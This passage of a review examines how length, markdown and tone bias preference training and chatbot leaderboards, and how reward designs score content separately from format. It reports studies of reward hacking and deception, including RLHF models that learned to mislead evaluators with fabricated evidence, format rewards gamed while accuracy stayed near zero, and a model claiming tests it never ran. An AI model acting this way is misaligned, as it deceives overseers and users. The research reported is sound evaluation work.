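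Their results with real annotators are less consistent. In MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, the annotators favoured longer answers and answers with markdown about equally, again by roughly 1 in log-odds. DPO on these judgments lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger one's from 310 to 378. But the share of answers with markdown rose only from 58 to 62 per cent in the smaller model and from 56 to 57 per cent in the larger one, and neither change exceeded the variation between training runs. How strongly a feature is associated with preference in the labels is evidently a poor guide to how much training will amplify it.

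The comparison is a little uneven because Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the markdown rate for length, which excludes markdown that simply came with longer answers, but did not adjust length for markdown. The rate also measures only whether an answer contains any markdown, so it would not change if a policy went from two bold phrases per answer to ten.

The trained policies showed some sign of a markdown preference. A DPO policy implies a reward for each answer, based on how much training has changed that answer's probability. This implied reward predicted the annotators' choices about 7 percentage points better on pairs that differed in markdown than on pairs that did not. The implied reward can therefore contain a preference even when the format of the answers hardly changes. Lamparth and colleagues describe a different mismatch for length. The implied reward of a standard DPO policy correlates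 only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy, so a test on the original pairs would miss most of the length bias.

### Length as the only reward

Before these studies of bold type and lists, Singhal and colleagues had tested in 2023 how much of the gain from preference training a reward for length could reproduce by itself. They replaced the reward model with

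R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack Exchange. On the first two datasets, as described earlier, this reward did about as well with simulated judges as the learned reward did. On Stack Exchange the length-only policy beat the starting model 59 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 57 per cent there, so the judges may have liked length for its own sake.

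The researchers also removed the KL penalty from the length-only training. On WebGPT and RLCD, the answers grew by another 50 to 65 tokens, but the win rates fell to 53 and 51 per cent. This supports their suspicion that the penalty had made the policy fill the extra length with something useful.

At the time, the results cast doubt on both the reward models and the evaluation, which used simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. But some experiments produced gains without added length. On Stack Exchange, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs balanced for length, and the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203. The annotators preferred its answers to the 257-token answers from standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training kept answers at 128 tokens instead of 230, and the shorter answers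 won 49 per cent of comparisons with the longer ones, so the extra length made little difference to the annotators' preferences.

Later work confirms that training still pushes models towards longer answers, and that a policy can improve without lengthening them. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat models, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-aware variant of GRPO raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. Some of that gain might come from other format features. Lamparth and colleagues investigate this kind of shift by adding a length penalty to GRPO.

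### Human approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately, on tasks with known answers. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either a general reward model, based on Arena votes, or one built for the task. In the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

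After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model, 6.0 with the task-specific one and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted also rose, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the general reward model, from 41.0 to 65.1 with the task-specific one, and from 29.6 to 47.9 in programming. The evaluators were still careful, as they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before training.

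Format explains only a small part of this. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments, which are changes of content. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, which is closer to a change of format. Evaluators therefore relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and the faulty programs often passed them.

The story results are much less general than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The policy therefore had little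 chance to learn which answer was right, and a wrong answer with a plausible argument could receive as much reward as a correct one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, whose context window is long enough for the stories, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, along with the reward. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the policy's text and withheld the story from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

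Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often can't check a long text either. That is true of some evaluations, but they did not mention the restriction in their paper and presented the set-up as standard practice. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so it does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The cuts affected about a third of the prompts in the programming task, and nobody has yet rerun that experiment with the full text.

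## Rankings with length and markdown held constant

A ranking based only on wins cannot show how much of a model's success comes from long, heavily formatted answers. Two leaderboards, AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, and Arena, where visitors vote, have tried to estimate that share by regression and remove it. In both regressions, the verdict depends partly on which model wrote the answer and partly on how the answer looks. Setting the format part to zero estimates how the models would compare if their answers looked alike.

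### AlpacaEval at equal length

AlpacaEval's developers did not at first correct for length, because people in the data they examined had shown a preference for long answers similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how easy this was by changing only the instructions to a model. The baseline, a GPT-4 Turbo preview from November 2023, won 64.3 per cent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9 per cent when asked to be concise.

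Their correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A logistic regression predicts the verdict on each prompt x from three terms:

P(m beats b | x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under test and b the baseline.

- θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the weight of length. The tanh function makes large differences count for less and less. A lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a lead of two as 0.96, and no lead counts for more than 1.
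- γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, which may be better at coding, say, than at other tasks. The factor ψ_m − ψ_b lets difficulty affect models differently. This term is there to make the other estimates more precise.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all 805 prompts:

100 · E_x[ σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

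The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50 against itself, and if one model scores 30 against another, the other scores 70.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged. Each model also gets its own length coefficient, which depends on whether that model does better on the prompts where its answers are relatively long.

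On the March 2024 leaderboard, the length correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, and it climbed 20 places. An open Mistral model from Snorkel, trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, wrote answers 28 per cent longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

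The correction also made it harder to change a model's score by prompting. The GPT-4 Turbo preview's win rate now ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent, depending on the instruction. The improvement is less obvious for some other models. The June 2023 GPT-4 ranged from 9.4 to 23.2 per cent before the correction and from 21.6 to 33.8 after it, so the gap shrank by less than two points. Dubois and colleagues measure the variation relative to the average win rate, which had roughly doubled, so a similar gap looks much smaller. Some of the gap may be fair, because a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful.

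Length-Controlled AlpacaEval reports, as its main evidence of validity, that correcting for length raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07 in a bootstrap test of the improvement). But Arena's ranking at the time did not correct for length, and its voters also liked longer answers, so a judge with no length bias should disagree with that ranking to some extent. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 had preferred length more strongly than the voters did, and that the correction brought the two closer together.

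A developer can exploit this kind of correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where they are very good and about as long as the baseline's. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent and the length-controlled one 25.9. They therefore added a penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes losses first to the model's general weakness. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. A simpler method, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did much worse. The same manipulation raised its score by about 41 points.

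Researchers continued to use the length-controlled score to compare small trained models, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments with DPO and PPO. The score is less suitable for ranking the strongest current models, because its baseline is now three years old and models that beat it nearly every time will all score close to 100.

### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* begins with two puzzles about the leaderboard: why the small model GPT-4o mini did so well, and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. The correction adds format to the Bradley–Terry formula:

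P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The list z contains four differences between their answers, in length, headers, bold elements and lists, and γ contains one coefficient for each. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

For each feature, the difference is relative to the total:

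(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. It fitted the regression with all four features, and again with only some of them:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
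|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, as it usually does, then an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56 per cent of the time when the models are equally strong. An answer of the same length but one standard deviation ahead on all three markdown features wins 52 per cent of the time. Without length in the regression, the markdown figure would be 55 per cent, so most of markdown's apparent advantage arises because answers with more markdown tend to be longer.

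Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its battles against a rival, which is 0.405 in log-odds. Its answers contain as much markdown as the rival's but are consistently 1.2 standard deviations longer. With a length coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 0.30 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to an adjusted win rate of 52.6 per cent.

The 0.249 length coefficient is estimated from all battles on the site, not just those between these two models. The deduction would therefore be 0.30 even if the people who compared this pair did not care about length, or if the longer answers deserved every vote they won. AlpacaEval's correction is more flexible because it fits a length coefficient for each model, but it estimates each one from only 805 verdicts.

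Estimating even one shared coefficient takes many votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models with the same method, obtained length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 from two stages of its voting. The 95 per cent intervals, −0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559, are both compatible with Arena's figure. But in the example above, the lower estimate would give the model an adjusted win rate of 55 per cent, while the higher one would give it 48 per cent and put it behind its rival.

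Simple counts of preferred answers can suggest a preference for length merely because strong models write longer answers. The regression avoids this error by accounting for each model's usual success with a separate strength term. The length coefficient then depends mainly on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual for that pairing.

Before the correction, five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard. The table shows their ranks and Claude 3 Opus's under each version of the regression.

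| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version of the ranking. GPT-4o mini fell further on the harder prompts, from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

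The ranking depends on which features the regression controls for. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with a control for length alone, eight with a control for markdown alone, and six with both. When the regression leaves out length, the markdown coefficients absorb some of its effect, so the correction probably ranks models that write plain text too high. Any other omitted feature that correlates with markdown could distort the ranking in the same way.

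### Tone and emojis

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject. They fitted one regression with all the features and another with only emojis and tone.

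| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Every answer has exactly one tone, so a tone's coefficient is meaningful only relative to the others. Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the differences are small compared with the coefficient for length. Adding length and markdown to the regression reduces the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third.

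The coefficient for emojis is slightly negative and almost zero, so the regression provides no evidence that emojis won votes by themselves. They may attract attention in responses from models such as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which dropped under this control, but a drop like that must come mainly from length, markdown and tone.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat the others, without controlling for anything. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. This advantage is much larger than the coefficients suggest, probably because the comparison also includes every other difference between the answers and the models that wrote them. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time and neutral ones 54 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that these are often answers to people who asked the chatbot to insult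 them for fun. If so, the users requested the tone, and it counts as part of the content of those answers.

### What the correction removes

Both corrections subtract an estimated effect of length, which can go wrong in two ways. Even if the estimate is accurate, the correction may remove something that benefits users. The estimate may also be wrong because it includes the effect of something else that correlates with length.

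Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step through which the model affects the judge's verdict. The model writes longer answers, and the judge prefers them because they are longer. They want to remove this effect and keep the model's direct effect on the verdict. This makes sense if the judge rewards length itself. But if an answer about a medicine is longer because it also warns against taking it with alcohol, the effect that passes through length includes the value of the warning, and the correction lowers the model's rank for being more useful.

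Controlling for loading time in Scale AI's ranking raises the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh when Scale AI held only loading time constant. The model was slow because it was thinking, so where thinking improved its answers, the correction removed some of the credit for that improvement as well as any credit for the delay itself.

The other problem is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the answer explains its steps. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, so longer answers can win even if nobody likes length itself.

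A constructed example shows how far off the ranking can be. Voters reward only answers that show their working, which adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Model A shows its working on 80 per cent of prompts and model B on 20 per cent, independently of each other. A wins 64 per cent of battles and should rank higher, because it shows its working more often. But answers that show their working are always long and the others are always short, so the regression attributes A's whole advantage to length and ranks the two models as equals.

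Now add model C, which never shows its working but pads every answer until it is as long as a worked one. Padding wins no votes, so C is only slightly worse than B and beats it 45 per cent of the time. The adjusted win rate is 27 per cent, because the regression deducts a benefit that C never had. (The regression fits the votes among all three models perfectly, so a check of its predictions would reveal nothing wrong.)

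The adjustment for length can also be too small. If models write more when they can't answer correctly, some long answers will lose because they are wrong. This lowers the length coefficient, so the adjustment removes only part of the advantage a model gains by padding good answers.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and may miss some confounders, and Chen and colleagues give the same caution about tone. In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. In October 2026, *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French voting site compar:IA, still recommended that arenas run such experiments by randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical content. Length would be harder to test this way, as it also is with paired edits.

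### Whether good format should count

Even a perfectly estimated correction is open to the objection that good format is part of a good answer. A clear layout can save readers time. Someone choosing a chatbot will get answers with its usual length and headings, so the raw ranking may describe their experience better than one that holds formatting constant. LMSYS partly agrees, noting that people's preferences depend on both what a model says and how it says it.

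The regression can't divide a feature's effect into a deserved part and an excess. Removing only the excess would require a separate measure of what the format is worth to readers. Style control removes the whole effect associated with the features it includes, so it overcorrects whenever some of the bonus was fair. Dubois and colleagues concede something similar when they list as a limitation the assumption that one would want to compare models at equal length.

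An adjusted ranking is still worth publishing. A user who wants shorter answers or more headings can usually get them by asking, but asking a weak model for a correct proof is much less likely to help. A ranking that gives less credit for format therefore better reflects qualities that are hard to change by prompting. It also gives developers less reason to add formatting to win votes. *What Wins a Vote?* raises this concern, though its data could not show how much substance developers sacrifice for visible style.

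*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both the original and adjusted rankings and describing the adjustment as a choice. On compar:IA, models that format heavily, such as Mistral Large and gpt-oss-120b, fell after the adjustment, but according to the study, the drop alone does not prove that their original ranks were inflated. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how sensitive its position is to the measured features, but neither rank shows whether the model's claims are true.

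### How Arena uses style control now

Style control began as an optional view of the leaderboard and, according to *RSI Arena*, became the default in May 2025. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when Arena was still called LMArena, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July of that year. This supports using the same correction from month to month, but not across all kinds of task.

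On 6 August 2025, Arena opened a leaderboard for models that answer using web search. Twenty days later, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that this leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects on search answers than on ordinary chat and Arena wanted to study them first. The entry does not describe the differences. One likely source is that search answers contain citations and web page material, which change their length and layout for reasons unrelated to decoration. *RSI Arena* excludes battles with web search from its ratings for a similar reason.

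Although Arena returned to the unadjusted model for search, its public leaderboard dataset now includes versions with and without style control for search, text, vision and documents. The leaderboards for web development, images and video have only one version each. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes an open-source package that fits both the ordinary model and the extended one, so outsiders can test other features on the votes that Arena releases.

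Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to format. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier answers. Since May 2026 Arena has included a term for each bias in the regression. The correction for position is easy to defend because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. The correction for shared organisation, like the one for length, may remove some quality along with the bias. LMArena had found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the conversation so far came from other Gemini models, and they may really continue such conversations better.

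## Scoring content directly

Style control takes a judgment of the whole answer and subtracts the estimated effect of its format. The alternative is to score the content on its own scale, which leaves less of a format effect to subtract.

### Separate grades

Wu and Aji found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar did, and proposed grading such qualities separately. In their Multi-Elo system, judges compare two answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each quality gets its own Elo rating, a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess. A fluent answer with wrong facts can then rate high on language and low on accuracy, whereas a single overall rating would combine the two.

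Language-model judges became markedly better at assessing factual accuracy when they gave separate grades, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. This is probably because a separate question about accuracy only helps a judge who can tell whether an answer is accurate. A crowd worker who doesn't know the date of a treaty, and doesn't look it up, can only judge how the answer reads. A language model may know the date, but it still sees the bold type while it grades accuracy. Separate grades therefore make it easier to keep format out of the accuracy score, but they don't guarantee it. The weaker format differences in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded by aspect, are consistent with this.

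Another design keeps a single verdict and tells the judge what to disregard. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare policies trained with ten reward models. Five of the reward models stayed confident in the right preference when prompts contained noise such as typing errors or answers had a different style, and five did not. Each reward model was used to train one policy under ordinary conditions and another with noisy prompts and restyled answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies, instructed to judge only logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, format and language. The policy from the noisy run tended to do worse when the reward model was less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

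The instruction suits this experiment, because the noisy run changes style on purpose and an ordinary judge might have rewarded or punished the change. But the result depends on GPT-5 following it, and a similar prompt did not reduce the style bias of the judges that Ji and colleagues tested. "Depth" also lets length back in, as it does in the MT-Bench prompt. (The correlation probably looks stronger than it would among ten reward models picked at random, because Zang and colleagues took theirs from the two ends of the scale.)

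### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena took a more laborious route in July 2026, when it added an optional ranking that combines votes with a check of the facts. The ranking covers text and web search. Arena describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of battles and extract the atomic claims from each answer, meaning statements small enough to be true or false by themselves. Keep only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web.
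2. Have search agents, language models that look things up online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Calibrate these estimates on claims with verified labels, so that about 80 per cent of the claims rated 0.8 are in fact true.
3. Average the probabilities for each answer, and convert the gap between the two averages into an outcome between 0 and 1.
4. Fit one rating per model to the votes and these outcomes together.

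Most formatting drops out at the first step, because a claim in bold is the same claim as one in plain text. The third step uses

outcome for A = σ( (q_A − q_B) / T )

where q_A and q_B are the two averages and T is a constant. If A's claims average 0.95, B's average 0.80 and T is 0.05, A gets 95 per cent of a win. Arena sets T so that these outcomes vary as much as the human votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so T is probably small, and a fairly modest gap in accuracy may count as a nearly complete win.

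Often only one answer contains checkable claims. If those claims are true on the whole, the battle counts as a tie, and if they are false on the whole, that answer loses. When neither answer contains checkable claims, the battle contributes only its vote. An answer without checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality.

The ratings minimise a combined loss:

L = (1 − w) · L_votes + w · L_facts + a small penalty on extreme ratings

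Both main terms are Bradley–Terry losses, and the weight w on factuality is 0.25. Suppose there are only two models, each loss is an average over its battles, and the small penalty is negligible. The fitted probability that A beats B is then 0.75 times A's share of the votes plus 0.25 times its average factual outcome. If A wins 60 per cent of the votes but averages only 0.30 on facts, it stays ahead with 52.5 per cent. With 55 per cent of the votes, it would fall just behind. A deficit on facts has to be three times as large as the lead in votes to cancel it. A sufficiently popular model could therefore stay ahead despite a moderate deficit on facts, although Arena says that this weight makes it essentially impossible for models that are not factual to top the leaderboard.

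At launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims, including over 1.3 million from roughly 130,000 text battles and over 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. Text answers contained five claims on average, and search answers nearly ten. The checks rated 87 per cent of the text claims and 89 per cent of the search claims true.

Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from human votes. Arena takes this as a reason to measure both. A refusal contains no errors but loses votes, while a long answer with many factual claims can win the vote even if some of them are wrong. The correlation is between overall scores for each model, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

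Most of the models that voters ranked highest fell as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 fell sharply. Some of the fall among top-ranked models would happen with any second measure only weakly related to the first, because the leaders on one measure will on average be closer to the middle on the other. The fall is therefore poor evidence that popular models win votes by hiding errors.

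### What a fact check leaves out

Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since a chat model has to communicate well. Its deeper concern is that a stylish answer can hide errors, and it would rather look for the errors than treat style as a sign of them. This meets the main objection to style control, that it also removes credit for useful formatting, because a fact check does not penalize a helpful heading.

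Padding, like hidden errors, can distort the score. An accurate answer padded to twice its length keeps any votes the padding won, and those votes make up three quarters of the weight unless the regression also holds style constant. Padding can also improve the factual score. An answer with one true claim and one false one averages about 0.5, and adding eight safe, true claims raises that to about 0.9. The average also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong birth year.

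The check doesn't cover opinions or fiction. It can verify the president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job. In about a quarter of text battles, neither answer contained a checkable claim. The check also doesn't measure relevance or catch omissions, so an answer about a medicine can leave out the warning about alcohol and still contain no false statements. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also excludes false statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's report that it ran tests it never ran.

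The same page calls the checking "very pedantic". It says factuality does not get the full weight because most people would prefer a helpful, detailed answer that is 90 per cent true to an entirely true one that says very little, except when the stakes are extremely high. Arena relies on votes to penalise uninformative answers.

These gaps matter more when a fact check becomes a training reward, because optimisation can exploit them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes an early experiment in which the model gave a detailed and accurate but mostly irrelevant answer. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about that subject.

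The reward in that paper therefore has three parts:

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if the answer beats a reference answer]

T is the total number of claims, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail with diminishing returns, and the third is a language model's judgment of overall quality and relevance. An answer that lacks the required reasoning and answer sections gets −1 instead.

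Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on this reward with GRPO raised its share of supported claims from 45.0 to 68.1 per cent, averaged over six test sets. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the starting model's 54.4 per cent of the time. DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy alone, with both answers of similar length, achieved almost the same accuracy (67.8 per cent) but won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons. The algorithms also differ, so the extra reward terms may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o may also have favoured the more detailed answers for their length. The third part of the reward is an LLM judge, which could reintroduce format bias into training.

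*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omissions by rewarding recall as well as accuracy, using a checklist of facts that the starting model can state correctly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives a long answer its full factual score only if every claim is supported, and subtracts separate penalties for format and information density. By itself, the all-or-nothing factual score favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims earns the full score 60 per cent of the time, and one with twenty claims earns it 36 per cent of the time.

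### Answers that a program can check

Content is easiest to score separately from format when a program can check the final answer. The program has to find that answer, so developers ask the model to follow a template, typically with the reasoning between a pair of tags and the answer in a marked box. In this kind of work, "format" usually means that machine-readable template rather than visual styling for a reader.

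Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, keep the two in separate terms:

R = 0.9 · R_accuracy + 0.1 · R_format

A wrong answer in the right template scores 0.1, and a right answer scores 1. Despite this small weight, format can influence training as strongly as correctness normally does when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If four of eight wrong answers to a prompt follow the template, those four score 0.1 and the rest score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the rewards are rescaled to +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers would get the same values.

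Liu and colleagues avoid this case with a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers. Once all the answers in a group follow the template, the format term is the same for each of them and cancels out.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes how, without such protection, the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero, and the total reward looks like progress. This matches the earlier calculation, in which bold type, already common in the starting model's output, increased faster than correct solutions.

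Even without such a failure, a format term makes training curves misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards in one set of runs. Early in training, the share of exactly correct answers was nearly the same for all three (4.5 to 4.8 per cent), but the average reward was 0.045 when it depended on exact matches alone and 0.113 when it combined partial credit for overlapping words with a format term. The run with the format term later reached the highest reward but had the lowest peak rate of correct answers, at 20.5 per cent compared with 21.6 and 21.9 for the other two. That difference is too small to show that the format term did harm, but the higher reward was not evidence of better answers.

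### Format as a condition

*What Broke & Why* recommends multiplying the two terms instead of adding them, so that an answer earns credit only if it follows the template and its content is right. *CAS* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching, compromises by making the effect of format depend on correctness. The table shows the scores under each design, assuming that the program can still read the answer when the template is broken.

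| Design | Right, template followed | Right, template broken | Wrong, template followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Conditional term (*CAS*) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pass-or-fail gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A gate makes most sense when the user needs the format. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) trains agents to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. An agent could write markdown into a file with a Word extension and still get partial credit from a simulated user that scored only the text. The researchers therefore added a gate that gave missing or malformed files zero reward before the text was scored. In runs with a small Gemma 4 model, the reward collapsed after step 40 without the gate and improved steadily with it. The collapse suggests unstable training more than successful exploitation, but the gate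 is easy to justify because a valid file is part of what the user asked for.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that reasons in Cantonese, and in *CantoneseLLM v2* they explain why they made language a multiplier in the reward rather than an added term. If language had been one of four auxiliary terms that together made up half the score, it would have counted for an eighth of the total, while a correct answer counted for half. The policy could then have gained reward by reasoning in whichever language produced more correct answers. As a multiplier, applied after a pass-or-fail check of the template, language can reduce the whole score to a tenth or to zero.

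Other evidence counts against strict conditions. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple added format rewards often worked best in mathematical training. A rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, meant to stop the model from continuing with gibberish, led to early collapse. Nearly every answer may fail a strict gate at first, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Something similar happened in a run described in *What Broke & Why*, where a 256-token limit cut off every answer. A gate is therefore safer after the model has learned the template, for instance by imitating examples.

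### Following the template without doing the work

A model can satisfy a format term with very little content. After training on example answers, one of Cheng and colleagues' models left out the reasoning in 64.5 per cent of its outputs. Their gate therefore rejects reasoning sections that are empty or contain only a placeholder such as "none" or "null". *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, which would reject a placeholder but not 100 characters of filler.

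*Structure Over Scale* (2026) caps its format bonus at 0.75, so following the template alone never earns as much as a correct answer, which is worth 1 point. It also subtracts 0.6 for an empty reasoning section. But the closing tag and the presence of an answer earn 0.375 each, so a wrong answer that follows the template is still rewarded, and it earns 0.15 even when the reasoning section is empty.

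Length can also return as part of the format score. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics students, reports that the model often gave a correct answer with too little explanation. Its reward therefore multiplies accuracy by a format score that increases with the length of the solution and also depends on that length relative to the reasoning. Students may well benefit from fuller explanations, but counting characters cannot distinguish explanation from padding. Cheng and colleagues' auxiliary terms also include answer length and reasoning length. Under their formula, a wrong answer in the right language and template can earn up to half the maximum score.

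The accuracy term can also be incomplete. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the full answer has twelve digits but the program checks only the last two. A model that copies a hint containing those two digits into the required template gets the same reward as one that works out all twelve. Partial credit carries a similar risk. *What Broke & Why* reports that a search agent's reward for overlapping words held at 0.50 while the share of its answers that were exactly correct fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

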